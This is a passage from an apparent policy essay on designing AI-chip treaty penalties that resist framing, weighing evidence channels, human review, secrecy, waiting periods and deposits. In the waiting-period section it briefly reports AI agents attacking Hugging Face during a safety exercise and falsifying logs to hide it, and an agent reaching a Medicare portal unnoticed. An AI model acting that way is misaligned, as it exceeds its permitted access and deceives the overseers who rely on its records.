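Even two fully independent channels do not help much if both are easy to fake. In the earlier example with a published rule, a near-certain enforcer and no time for checks, an attempt was worth 59 to Ardia. Two independent channels reduce that to 38.8 if faking the second one lowers Ardia's payoff by another 5. With these numbers, Ardia would still gain from framing unless there were at least five independent channels, and all five would detect a real violation only 59% of the time. If Ardia could fake each channel with probability 0.4, two channels would reduce the value of an attempt to −6.8, and both would detect a real violation 81% of the time. A designer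 should therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake before adding more channels.

### When the lost detection is worth bearing

Requiring two channels is acceptable if the penalty still deters Belmar. Suppose, as before, that Belmar would lose 200 from a chip ban and gain 150 from a secret data centre. If nobody is framing it, its expected loss from cheating is 180 with one channel and 162 with two. Both exceed the gain, so Belmar complies. With three channels, the expected loss falls to about 146, and Belmar would do better to build the data centre.

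The risk of being framed complicates this, because Belmar may be punished even if it complies. Let f be the chance that somebody tries to frame it. If forgeries do not add to a guilty Belmar's risk, cheating raises its chance of punishment by 0.9 − 0.8f with one channel and by 0.81 − 0.64f with two. Two channels therefore deter cheating better only if f is above about 56%. So if Ardia would keep trying to frame Belmar regardless, adding a second weak channel usually weakens deterrence slightly, although it protects Belmar from some wrongful bans.

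If the second channel instead makes framing so unattractive that Ardia gives up, cheating raises Belmar's risk by the full 0.81. That is better than one channel whenever f would otherwise have been above about 11%. Whether the second channel is worth the loss therefore depends largely on whether it stops the attempts or only makes some of them fail.

Disagreement between the channels is also useful. When Belmar really cheats, exactly one of the two channels reports it 18% of the time. If the treaty sends inspectors in those cases and bans chips immediately only when both channels report a violation, only 1% of real violations go unnoticed. Ardia's forgeries also produce a disagreement 32% of the time, which gives inspectors a chance to find them. This requires the treaty to fix the response to each combination of reports in advance. If officials could decide case by case, the extra information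 might make them hesitate and so weaken deterrence, as Baliga and colleagues found.

How long a violation lasts also matters. A secret data centre is useful to Belmar only if it runs for months. If each month's checks are independent, a pair of channels that misses the centre 19% of the time in one month will miss it less than 4% of the time over two. Ardia also gets another chance each month to forge evidence, and at least one of two attempts would succeed 87% of the time, unless a failed forgery alerts the inspectors. The inspectors should therefore investigate failed forgeries rather than simply discard them.

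The loss matters most when a violation is quick and its effects are permanent. If Belmar could finish a forbidden training run in three weeks and keep the resulting AI system, detecting the run in the second month would be too late. A designer might then let evidence from one channel trigger a mild, easily reversed response, such as a pause in chip deliveries. The evidence can safely be weaker when an innocent Belmar would lose less from a mistake.

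### Who may submit evidence

YouTube found far more abuse on its public copyright form than in its tools for vetted users, which suggests that it matters who can start a case. A treaty could let only its own sensors and inspectors supply evidence for an automatic penalty. Member states, companies and whistleblowers could still report their suspicions, but a report would lead to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty.

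This division keeps useful tips without letting an informant or a member's intelligence service trigger a ban. Talos pointed out that organisations with intercepted messages or human sources may have the best evidence and be least willing to share it. Suppose Corvan says a secret source has seen a Belmari data centre. Corvan may be telling the truth, but Belmar cannot examine the source, which Ardia may have deceived. Inspectors could use the claim to decide where to look, but if they find nothing, the claim should not count as a second channel.

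Published research needs similar treatment. Talos warned that when an independent company publicly blames the wrong party for an attack, the guilty government can quote that company to deny responsibility. If a trigger rule counted public reports as evidence, one company's mistake could incriminate an innocent state, and every company that repeated it would seem to confirm it. A guilty Belmar could also quote the reports that cleared it.

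Limits on submission can cause inspectors to miss violations, because outsiders may be the only ones who notice them if the treaty's staff are biased or its sensors cover some countries badly. The treaty could give outsiders the right to a written explanation when officials decide not to investigate a serious report. Its staff should also record who submitted each report, and keep the name confidential when a whistleblower would be in danger. Inspectors would then at least know if a state repeatedly sends false reports.

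These limits work best against open accusations, and Ardia makes none when it secretly alters an approved sensor's readings. To guard against such tampering, the treaty needs signed readings, independent channels and a record of everyone who has handled each reading.

### The accused state's own data

Belmar will often have the best evidence of its innocence. It knows where its chips are, how much electricity they use and what they have been running. The trigger rule should list in advance which of these records can stop a penalty, so that Belmar knows which to keep ready.

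It is hard to prove that something does not exist. Belmar can show inspectors an empty field if its accuser names a location, but it can't show them every building in the country. The treaty could require anyone alleging a secret site to give its location or identify particular chips. It could also set up a register of all advanced chips, so that Belmar could answer an accusation by accounting for its own. The register works only if few chips are missing from it.

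Belmar's records may also contain legitimate secrets, and it should not have to reveal them all to answer one charge. It could send the treaty body a short digital digest of its detailed records every day. A suitable digest reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the records would produce a different digest. If someone accuses Belmar, it can open only the relevant records, and inspectors can confirm that it has not changed them since sending the digest. The records could still have been inaccurate when Belmar made them, so inspectors would also need to compare some of them with the equipment.

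The same control over evidence that protects Belmar from being framed by Ardia would also help it break the cap undetected. If the rule requires a signed record from Belmar's own meters, Belmar can cheat and switch them off. Suppose it can disable this channel 70% of the time and blame a technical fault. The channel then detects a violation with probability 0.27 instead of 0.9, and the chance that both channels detect it falls from 0.81 to about 0.24.

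If the treaty treated missing records as a violation, Ardia could get Belmar punished by cutting a cable. A safer rule would require a prompt inspection whenever records are missing. Refusing to admit the inspectors would be Belmar's own act, which Ardia would find much harder to fake. The treaty could make an officially confirmed refusal punishable regardless of why the meter failed.

Belmar might also sign false readings to clear itself, so its signature is more convincing on a record that incriminates it than on one that helps it. The main worries about an incriminating record are a stolen key and a faulty or altered meter, because an innocent state has no reason to sign false evidence against itself. The rule could accept signed readings as one of two channels of evidence against Belmar but require inspectors to confirm any readings that Belmar uses in its defence.

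A second signature would help against both kinds of fraud. The treaty body could install its own sealed device next to Belmar's meter, so that a record counted only if both devices had signed it. If Ardia had a 20% chance of stealing each key and the thefts were independent, it would get both only 4% of the time. Belmar could not produce a false denial on its own. But the two devices would have to come from different makers, or one hidden flaw could expose both keys.

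Finally, a guilty Belmar could claim that somebody had stolen its keys, and after Turla nobody could dismiss that as absurd. The treaty might require states to report a theft before anyone accuses them, but an innocent Belmar might not know about the theft, just as the Iranian hackers almost certainly did not know that Turla was using their tools. Inspectors should therefore respond to a claim of theft by examining the machines that supposedly signed the records, before the ban if there is time. If the machines did the forbidden work, they may contain other traces of it. Belmar should not be able to avoid a ban merely by saying that a thief could have signed the records.

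## Deciding how much to automate, publish and delay

Inspectors can examine Belmar's machines before a ban only if the treaty gives them time, and their findings will help Belmar only if someone can still stop the penalty. A designer therefore has to decide whether a person must approve the penalty, how much of the trigger rule to publish, and how long the system waits before acting. These choices are separate. For example, requiring human approval doesn't guarantee a delay, because a president can approve a ban in a minute, while an automated system can be set to wait a month.

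### Whether a person must release the penalty

In 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union argued about whether to impose a penalty as severe as a nuclear strike on the evidence of warning signals alone. *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Lambert, 1973) reconstructs the exchange. On 27 April, the Soviet negotiator Semenov remarked that missile silos might already be empty when an enemy's weapons arrived, because early-warning systems would give the owner time to launch. On 12 May, his American counterpart, Smith, asked whether he meant that a government should launch "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals", before it had any other evidence of an attack. Smith said the United States wanted forces that could survive an attack so that it would not have to do this.

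Semenov answered three days later that his remark had nothing to do with accidental or provocative launches. On 19 May, Smith quoted Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird, who had told senators that launching on warning was very dangerous and that he hoped no administration would adopt it. Smith said he would welcome a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and another Soviet delegate later told the Americans that his side considered the question closed. Lambert records no equivalent Soviet statement.

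Laird's words did not bind any later government. But the American position is useful to a treaty designer because it separates the certainty of a response from its speed. A chip ban can also wait for the evidence without becoming less certain, as long as Belmar cannot escape it by stockpiling chips during the inquiry.

The case for leaving people out is that it makes the threat more credible. If officials could withhold punishment, Belmar could cheat and then offer Corvan a trade deal in return for mercy. Officials may also refuse to punish because they honestly doubt that Belmar is guilty. Suppose the treaty works so well that there is only a 2% chance that Belmar is cheating in a given year. If the monitoring system flags 90% of cheats and 5% of compliant states, the chance that Belmar is guilty after an alarm is 27%. An official who wants to be 75% sure would refuse to release the ban.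 If Belmar foresees this, it can cheat safely, so the treaty's success at preventing cheating ends up removing its deterrent. Baliga and colleagues point out the same effect in cyber conflict, where a threat that deters more attacks makes a larger share of the remaining alarms false.

The case for human judgement is that people can stop when something looks wrong. In 1998, American investigators blamed Iraq for the teenagers' intrusions, a case known as Solar Sunrise. According to Baliga and colleagues, the United States was already preparing for possible military action in Iraq in support of UN weapons inspections. The strike team had gone to Abu Dhabi, but investigators identified the teenagers before anyone retaliated against Iraq for the intrusions.

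Human judgement partly caused that mistake and also corrected it. The technical trail led to the United Arab Emirates, but the confrontation with Iraq presumably made Baghdad seem the obvious suspect. A machine that followed the addresses would have wrongly identified the Emirates as the culprit, and nothing would have prompted it to keep investigating after it had acted.

A more recent case involved an AI error. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese column, retells a CNN report about the conflict between the United States and Iran that spring. An American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. CNN had four sources, but the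 Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the incident. If the account is right, several people believed the report, and the check that caught the error came very late.

Requiring a person to release an automated action gives one more chance to notice a mistake, but only if that person really examines the case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from their talks included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that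 the governments still have to decide how much human participation would be enough. An official who approved every recommendation without examining it would comply with the wording of such an agreement but add no protection.

Having an official matters less than what the official is allowed to consider. The table compares an official who may ask only whether the evidence is genuine with one who may refuse for any reason. It uses the earlier baseline, in which framing is worth V to Ardia, and Belmar would lose 200 from a ban and gain 150 from a secret data centre. The sensors catch 90% of real violations.

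| Who releases the ban | Forgeries stopped | Real cases stopped | V | Belmar's expected loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | +30.5 | 171 |
| An official who checks the evidence | 60% | 10% | +2 | 154 |
| An official who may refuse for any reason | 50% | 50% | +6.8 | 86 |

With the first official, framing is barely worthwhile and Belmar still complies, but the second makes framing slightly more attractive and Belmar cheats. A treaty could therefore let reviewers stop a ban only if they name the record they believe is false and give their reasons in writing, and it could remove reviewers who stop one without such grounds. Armed forces do something similar when they announce a doctrine and penalise commanders who depart from it. Baliga and colleagues give this as an example of how a defender can commit itself while people still make the decisions.

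The treaty also has to settle what happens if the reviewers do nothing. If a ban needs their signature, Belmar can escape it by bribing or threatening them, or by keeping them arguing. If the ban takes effect unless they object, Ardia can try to keep Belmar's evidence from reaching them in time. The ban should probably take effect by default, since otherwise a guilty state benefits from every delay, but only after the treaty body has confirmed that the reviewers received Belmar's reply.

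### How much of the rule to publish

A published rule deters best when states know exactly what will happen to them. Baliga and colleagues quote a letter in which American senators of both parties told the president that the lack of clearly stated consequences had invited cyberattacks. But Ardia can also learn from a published rule what its forgery has to achieve. In the earlier example, this raised the chance that planted records would meet the rule from 0.5 to 0.8.

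One option is to keep the threshold secret. The American delegation considered the value of such uncertainty in 1970, when it suspected that Moscow wrongly believed the United States had a policy of launching on warning. General Ogarkov of the Soviet delegation had complained privately that an American general ought to know the answer to Smith's question, and had claimed that Soviet doctrine came from American manuals. The Americans saw both some deterrent value and some danger in the misunderstanding, and on balance recommended correcting it. A country that expects its rival to launch early has a reason to launch even earlier. That danger applies only weakly to the treaty, because a chip ban would not cause the same kind of panic, but if Belmar expected to lose its chips over an innocent reading, it might well start hoarding them.

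A secret can also leak, and a state that wants to frame a rival has a strong motive to steal it. If enforcement is nearly certain and there is no time for checks, a 30% chance of a leak would raise the average value of framing from 30.5 to about 39. Unlike publication, a leak to Ardia alone would not help Belmar prepare its defence.

Secrecy also weakens consent, because Belmar's government would have to ask its parliament to accept a penalty without being able to explain when it applies. Nobody outside the treaty body could check whether the rule was fair. After a ban, Belmar might suspect that officials had changed the threshold to catch it. To address that suspicion, the treaty body could send every member a cryptographic hash of the rule in advance and reveal the rule after the ban, so that members could confirm that it hadn't changed. But a parliament deciding whether to join would still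 be unable to see the rule.

Randomness is another way to surprise a framer. Suppose the system sends a random half of its cases to a council that acts only one time in five, and punishes the rest almost always. Then r falls from 0.95 to 0.575. The value of framing falls from 30.5 to 11.8, but Belmar's expected loss from cheating also falls, from 171 to about 104, so it builds the secret data centre. The lottery lowers r for true accusations as well as forged ones. No level of randomness can both deter Belmar and make framing unprofitable in this example, because the first requires r to be above 0.83 and the second requires it to be below 0.34.

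Random review works better if the reviewers are good at spotting forgeries, but a treaty body would then have little reason to choose cases at random. Auditors do so because they have too many cases to check, whereas a treaty body would probably receive few enough serious accusations to review every one.

Random selection is more useful before anyone has been accused. Every month, inspectors could visit a random tenth of the data centres in the treaty's records. If Ardia's imaginary data centre needs six months of records to look plausible, there is a 47% chance that an inspector will visit the empty field before the rule is met. Ardia cannot prevent the visit by studying the rule, and random visits do not let any real violator escape punishment. However, inspectors who expect to find nothing may stop looking. Baliga and colleagues mention this problem in research on audits, where the person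 who promised to monitor may later have no incentive to do so. The treaty should therefore fix the number of visits and draw the sites in front of all its members.

A treaty body can sensibly publish what counts as a violation, what evidence proves it and what the penalty is, while keeping secret where inspectors will go next and some of the tests they use to detect forgeries. If one of those tests leaks, the treaty body can replace it without asking members to agree to a new rule.

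### How long to wait

An incident in 2026 gives a rough idea of how long it can take to identify an attacker. Between 11 and 13 July, somebody attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An enforcer that had to name a culprit on the day of the disclosure would have done so four days before OpenAI's finding.

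In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August. If a treaty had given the responsible party two weeks from the intrusion to explain itself, the deadline would have passed before that party knew about the intrusion. The waiting period should therefore begin when the accused state receives the evidence against it.

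In both cases, the company whose agents were responsible could search its own records and was not trying to frame anyone. Ardia would not search its records on Belmar's behalf. Clearing Belmar can still take much less time than finding the forger, as the 2018 Olympic attack showed, but researchers in that case needed almost a month to expose the forged clue. A week is therefore an optimistic estimate for clearing an innocent state, and a treaty that required proof of who forged the evidence might delay a decision for years.

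Waiting helps by raising d, the chance that somebody recognises a fake in time. Suppose each week of checking exposes half of the forgeries that have survived so far. With a near-certain enforcer, framing is worth this much to Ardia:

| Wait | d | V if the rule is unpublished | V if the rule is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +30.5 | +59 |
| One week | 0.5 | +6.8 | +21 |
| Two weeks | 0.75 | −5.1 | +2 |
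| Three weeks | 0.875 | −11.1 | −7.5 |

In this example, publishing the rule means the treaty needs about one more week of checking. The table assumes that inspectors can eventually expose any forgery. If 30% of Ardia's forgeries were too good to expose, framing under the published rule would still be worth at least 5.8 however long the delay, so the treaty would also need evidence that is hard to fake.

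Waiting does the most harm when the violation is quick, like the three-week training run mentioned earlier. If the monitors need ten days to notice the run, a two-week wait ends three days after the run does, and a ban on new chips may come too late to matter. If Belmar is guilty, it could also use the wait to buy more chips.

A temporary freeze would avoid much of this. On the day the rule is met, the treaty could stop chip deliveries to Belmar and order it to pause the disputed run, but delay the two-year ban until after the inquiry. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an innocent Belmar could resume the run where it left off. If Ardia's benefit is proportional to the length of the interruption, it gains about 2 from a two-week freeze but loses 17 on average from the framing attempt. In most weeks, framing Belmar just to cause a freeze would not be worthwhile.

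But Ardia could choose the week of the freeze, and a freeze just before Belmar finishes an important system might be worth far more than 2. A framer with little to lose could also try to cause one freeze after another. The treaty could make each freeze expire unless inspectors confirm part of the evidence, and bar a second freeze based on the same kind of record once the evidence for the first has proved false. Inspectors also need a way to tell whether Belmar has really paused. They can check this at a declared site with meters, but an order to pause has no effect at a secret site until they find it.

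### Using the time to consult

Time is useful only if the accused state can reach the people who decide. The first step is a direct line, such as the one the superpowers relied on for the notices they promised each other in 1971. Baliga and colleagues observe that each suspect will send whatever message makes its own punishment least likely, but they suggest that a defender might sometimes learn more by asking one suspect about the others. Doing so is risky when a state may be framing a rival, because Ardia would readily accuse Belmar. The inspectors should treat every state's messages as suggestions of what to check.

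A joint inquiry makes the findings easier to believe. The treaty's inspectors would examine the records and visit the site together with experts from Belmar and from a state that suspects it. The Soviet Union lost nothing by refusing Finland's offer of such an inquiry after Mainila, but a treaty can penalize refusal. Besides punishing Belmar for turning inspectors away, it could require the case to be dropped if an accuser withheld the evidence behind its accusation.

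The United States and China have begun setting up a channel that could one day carry such exchanges. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. China's State Council confirmed it the next day as a channel for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The two militaries already have a working group on crisis communication, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

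The AI channel was much less developed. In late September, Huxiu described it as still a concept, because the governments had not settled who would decide what counts as a serious threat to national security, or whether one side could set the threshold alone. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, listed other open questions: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government fails to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He said they would probably also need technical staff to run the channel.

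Officials made more announcements in November but gave few details. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on the 10th, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which he expected to include exchanges about testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. After the summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on their content or timing. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had scheduled the next round of AI talks for 27 November.

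Even when finished, the channel might help an innocent state less than the comparison with a nuclear hotline suggests. Bessent has described it as a way for either side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but Belmar has to answer for an incident that it did not cause or that never happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents are either accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. A staged incident would look like one of these, so the officials at each end would need a procedure for questioning an alert as well as for receiving it.

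Governments also cannot share information they do not yet have. If the channel had existed in July, the US government could not have warned anyone about the agents that attacked Hugging Face until OpenAI had identified them. In the Medicare case, it would have had nothing to report for at least a month. A treaty should therefore not treat an accused government's early silence, or its honest statement that it knows nothing, as a sign of guilt.

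### Matching the wait to the harm

The right length of wait depends on how fast the harm from a real violation grows and how much of a mistaken penalty nobody can undo. A designer can combine them in a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the accusation is false, and x the chance that another week of checking would expose a false one. W is the lasting harm from punishing an innocent state, and H is the lasting harm that a guilty state does in a week if nobody stops it. Waiting another week is worthwhile if

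p·x·W > (1 − p)·H

The left side is the expected harm that another week of checking would prevent, and the right side is the expected harm it would allow. Each week that the evidence survives checking makes a false accusation less likely, so p falls and eventually the wait should end.

Suppose that 30% of accusations are false at first and that a week of checking exposes half of the false ones that remain. W is 100 for a ban whose effects would be permanent, and 20 for one that the treaty body could mostly reverse. The rule then gives these waiting periods:

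| Lasting harm from a real violation each week | Penalty hard to undo (W = 100) | Penalty easy to undo (W = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five weeks | Three weeks |
| 10 | Two weeks | No wait |
| 40 | No wait | No wait |

The designers should choose the numbers and publish the resulting periods before any accusation arises. If officials estimated H case by case, a council hostile to Belmar would tend to judge the harm urgent, while a friendly one would tend to allow another week's delay.

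The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily, but a forbidden training run may do no harm until it finishes. The inspectors can then spend nearly all the remaining time investigating, as long as they know the finishing date and can still stop the run on the last day. If they are unsure of the date, they should pause the run before investigating.

The bottom left cell of the table is the most dangerous. The harm would happen so fast that the system acts at once, even though three in ten accusations are false and the damage to an innocent state would be permanent. Ardia can do the same calculation, so it would forge evidence of a nearly complete violation so that the system skips the checks. An urgent case should therefore trigger only a freeze that inspectors can lift, however alarming the evidence looks. The two-year ban should still wait for the inquiry.

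## Removing the framer's gain and making false accusation costly

Better evidence and longer waits lower Ardia's chance of success, but they don't change what it wins if it succeeds (B in the payoff formula) or what it loses if inspectors identify it (L). With a published rule, an enforcer almost certain to act and no time for checks, a prize of 100 gives Ardia an expected gain of 76, against an expected loss of 17 from the attempt. Ardia would have no reason to frame Belmar if the prize were below about 22.

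A milder ban would not achieve this. Belmar loses 200 from the two-year ban and would gain 150 from a secret data centre, and the system detects and punishes about 86% of real violations. Belmar must therefore lose at least 175 from the ban to be deterred, so the designer can reduce that loss by only about an eighth, which leaves Ardia a prize of 88. Instead, the share of Belmar's loss that becomes Ardia's gain would have to fall from half to about 13%.

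### Penalties that give a rival nothing

American trade law once let accusers collect the penalty. US companies can petition for duties on foreign competitors that sell goods in the United States at unfairly low prices, a practice called dumping. In 2000, Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which paid the duties to the companies that had supported the petition. Companies received over $1 billion in fiscal years 2001 to 2004, according to *International Trade* (GAO, 2005), a report by Congress's audit office. *Subsidizing Rent-Seeking* (Olson, 2004) estimated that the law increased the average number of petitions an industry filed each year by 34.9%.

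The estimate depends on her adjustments for imports, unemployment and other influences, because the yearly totals show no clear rise. The extra petitions were not necessarily false, since some companies with good cases may previously have thought a petition too expensive. The study therefore suggests that accusers respond to the offer of a share of the penalty, but it doesn't show how many would lie to get one. Senator Chuck Grassley said in a Senate Finance Committee statement (2005) that one of the 770 recipients had been comprehensively audited, and that the audit found it had substantially overstated the expenses used to set its payment. Congress voted in February 2006 to phase out the scheme.

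A company still benefits from a duty on a competitor's goods when the government keeps the money. A later GAO review examined the complaint that companies file meritless petitions to obstruct competition. Similarly, the part of B that comes from Belmar's delay is harder to remove than the part that passes to Ardia.

Suppose the treaty fined Belmar 200 instead of cutting off its chips. If Ardia and Corvan shared the fine, Ardia would receive 100. Using the money to reduce their membership fees would have the same effect, but less visibly. A trustee could instead hold the money during Belmar's appeal and return it with interest if Belmar won. If Belmar lost, the trustee could give the money to a cause that benefits no member, such as disaster relief in non-member countries. The money should not pay for the treaty's inspectors, because they would then profit from convictions.

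Ardia's only gain would then be a slightly poorer rival. However, a rich state might pay the fine and keep running its data centre, so the treaty would also have to require the site's closure. Belmar might also refuse to pay, which is a reason to make every member deposit the money before any dispute arises.

If the penalty is a chip ban, the designer can at least stop Ardia from buying the chips that Belmar loses. Suppose those chips account for 30 of Ardia's prize of 100. The treaty could hold the other members' purchases at their previous level and require chip makers to produce less while the ban lasts. Ardia's prize, B, would fall to 70, and the value of framing would fall from 59 to 36.2. Ardia would still frame Belmar, because most of its prize comes from delaying Belmar. The chip makers would lose sales, so they might help Belmar evade the ban unless somebody compensated them.

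Belmar could also lose privileges that have little to do with the race, such as its vote on the treaty's council or its right to technical help. Ardia would gain little from this, but the loss might not deter Belmar. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in a 2023 election. FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, called this a blow to Russian prestige but complained that members had imposed no consequences for Russia's use of chemical weapons.

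### Freezing everyone

A temporary freeze on all members would prevent Ardia from advancing while Belmar alone was frozen. It would also give every member a reason to help the inquiry finish quickly. But the leader would lose more from a freeze because its computers were producing more, so Ardia, which is behind, may welcome one.

Suppose that in a month's freeze Belmar loses 12 units, Corvan 8 and Ardia 3, and that Ardia values each unit Belmar loses at half a unit. The freeze is worth 0.5 × 12 − 3 = 3 to Ardia. If Ardia were the leader and its losses and Belmar's were swapped, the freeze would be worth 0.5 × 3 − 12 = −10.5 to Ardia. A universal freeze therefore discourages a leader from framing its rivals but can reward a trailing state for doing so.

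In an ordinary month, a gain of 3 would not justify a loss of 17 on the attempt. It might be worth it if Belmar were about to finish an important system, or if Ardia could keep improving its software while the freeze stopped everyone's large training runs. Countries outside the treaty would gain ground on all three members. Corvan, though innocent, would also lose 8 each time, so a framer who only wanted to do damage would do more of it for the same effort, which means a higher griefing factor. Over time, members might discourage honest accusations to avoid the freezes.

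A universal freeze therefore works best when the members are roughly level and an inquiry takes days. Otherwise, freezing only the disputed activity is probably better, even though it gives Ardia a small advantage.

### What existing treaties do about abusive accusations

Two arms control treaties have rules on abusive accusations, which apply to requests for an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Executive Council members (31 of 41) vote against it because they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

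After the inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right. If it did, the Council must examine whether the accuser should pay any of the costs, but it does not have to charge the accuser. The Council can also take other measures to redress the situation, but the article does not list them.

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has the opposite default, under which an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members approve it within 96 hours of the request. The accuser must rely on data from the treaty's monitoring system or on technical information it gathered lawfully, and the accused has up to 72 hours to explain. Both states can join the council's discussion but cannot vote. If the inspection goes ahead, the inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days, and a majority of all council members can then end the inspection.

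If the council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it must decide whether to penalise the accuser. It can make the accuser pay for the preparations, or suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to serve on the council. An accuser whose request merely fails to win 30 votes does not face these penalties.

Nobody has ever used any of these rules. The test ban treaty is not in force because 44 listed states must all ratify it first, and some, including the United States and China, have not. The chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997, but OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. Two years after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under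 the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) called such a request "uncharted territory".

States also make accusations in other ways. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used the Convention's clarification procedure against Russia, which replied eight days later (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). The five governments had concluded that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in a Russian prison (Permanent Representation of France to the OPCW, *Déclaration de la France prononcée par la délégation française*, 2026). The same month, Russia's envoy told the OPCW Council that Ukraine was planning to stage chemical incidents and blame Russian forces. *Ukraine's chemical weapon provocations, terrorism*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, gives no independent evidence for this claim.

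Neither accusation was a request for a challenge inspection, so the rules against abusing the right to request one would not apply to either, even if it were false. A designer who penalizes false accusations under only one formal procedure should expect dishonest accusers to make them another way.

The 12-hour vote could stop an obviously bad request but would be little use against a forgery as good as the one in the 2018 Olympic attack. This weakness is tolerable under the Convention because a mistaken request leads to an inspection, which harms the accused much less than a two-year chip ban. The same reasoning supports letting weaker evidence trigger an inspection but not a ban.

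### How large the loss must be

Ardia will not attempt a framing if e·L exceeds its expected gain minus the staging cost. With an expected gain of 76, a staging cost of 5 and a 0.3 chance (e) that investigators identify Ardia, L must exceed (76 − 5) ÷ 0.3, or about 237. The table shows how this threshold changes with the design and the chance of identification.

| Design | Expected gain | L needed if e = 0.1 | L needed if e = 0.3 | L needed if e = 0.6 |
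|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule, near-certain enforcer, no checks | 76 | 710 | 237 | 118 |
| The same, with the prize cut from 100 to 40 | 30.4 | 254 | 85 | 42 |
| The same smaller prize, and checks that catch 60% of fakes | 12.2 | 72 | 24 | 12 |

Since Ardia already loses 40 when investigators identify it, the treaty has to add a penalty of about 197 in the first row at e = 0.3 and nothing in the third. The penalties in the test ban treaty would fall far short of that. Even if the loss of its council seat and the bill for the preparations together came to 20, Ardia's expected loss would rise by only 6.

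One remedy is to make a false accuser suffer what the target would have suffered. Judges in the Book of Deuteronomy had to punish false witnesses this way. If Ardia would lose 200 from a two-year chip ban, as Belmar does, L rises to 240 and V falls from 59 to −1, so the penalty barely works. If Ardia is behind and uses fewer chips, it might lose only 150 from the same ban, and V would be +14. A matching penalty can fail because, in this example, Ardia's forgery succeeds 76% of the time but investigators identify Ardia only 30% of the time.

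A treaty could set a higher penalty, such as a five-year ban, but members might hesitate to impose it on circumstantial evidence. The longer ban would also increase the reward for falsely making a rival look like the framer. If Corvan could plant evidence that Ardia had forged the records against Belmar, Corvan might get Ardia banned for five years instead of two.

Deposits remove the need to collect a penalty afterwards. Each accuser would pay money to a trustee and lose it if the accusation proved false. Suppose investigators eventually disprove 60% of false accusations, twice as many as they can trace to a forger. A deposit of about 98 is then enough to deter Ardia from openly making a false accusation against Belmar. The investigators do not have to show who forged the evidence, because Ardia's name is on the accusation.

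The trustee should not automatically give Belmar a lost deposit, because Belmar could then leave signs of a violation that it knew it could disprove, wait for Corvan to accuse it, and collect the money. The trustee could instead compensate Belmar for provable losses and give any remainder to the same neutral cause as the fines.

### Framers whom liability does not reach

When Ardia secretly plants records, it has no deposit to lose and has made no request that the council could call abusive. Ardia could also pass the forged evidence to Corvan, which might believe it and make the accusation. Corvan would then lose its deposit, and Ardia would have harmed two rivals.

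Every member could instead make a deposit on joining, and lose it if investigators proved that it had planted evidence. This would cover secret framing, but it would again depend on identifying Ardia. The deposit would have to be about 197 at e = 0.3, and about 670 at e = 0.1. If an honest state expected to lose even 10% of a deposit of 670 through mistakes or hostile votes, joining would cost it 67. Some states could not afford the deposit, so the treaty might end up with only rich countries as members.

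A state outside the treaty has no deposit and no council seat to lose. Members could still refuse to sell it chips, which could be a serious threat if all the leading chip makers were in member states. No penalty would deter a framer with nothing left to lose, but reducing what it stands to gain from the framing might.

### Protecting honest accusers

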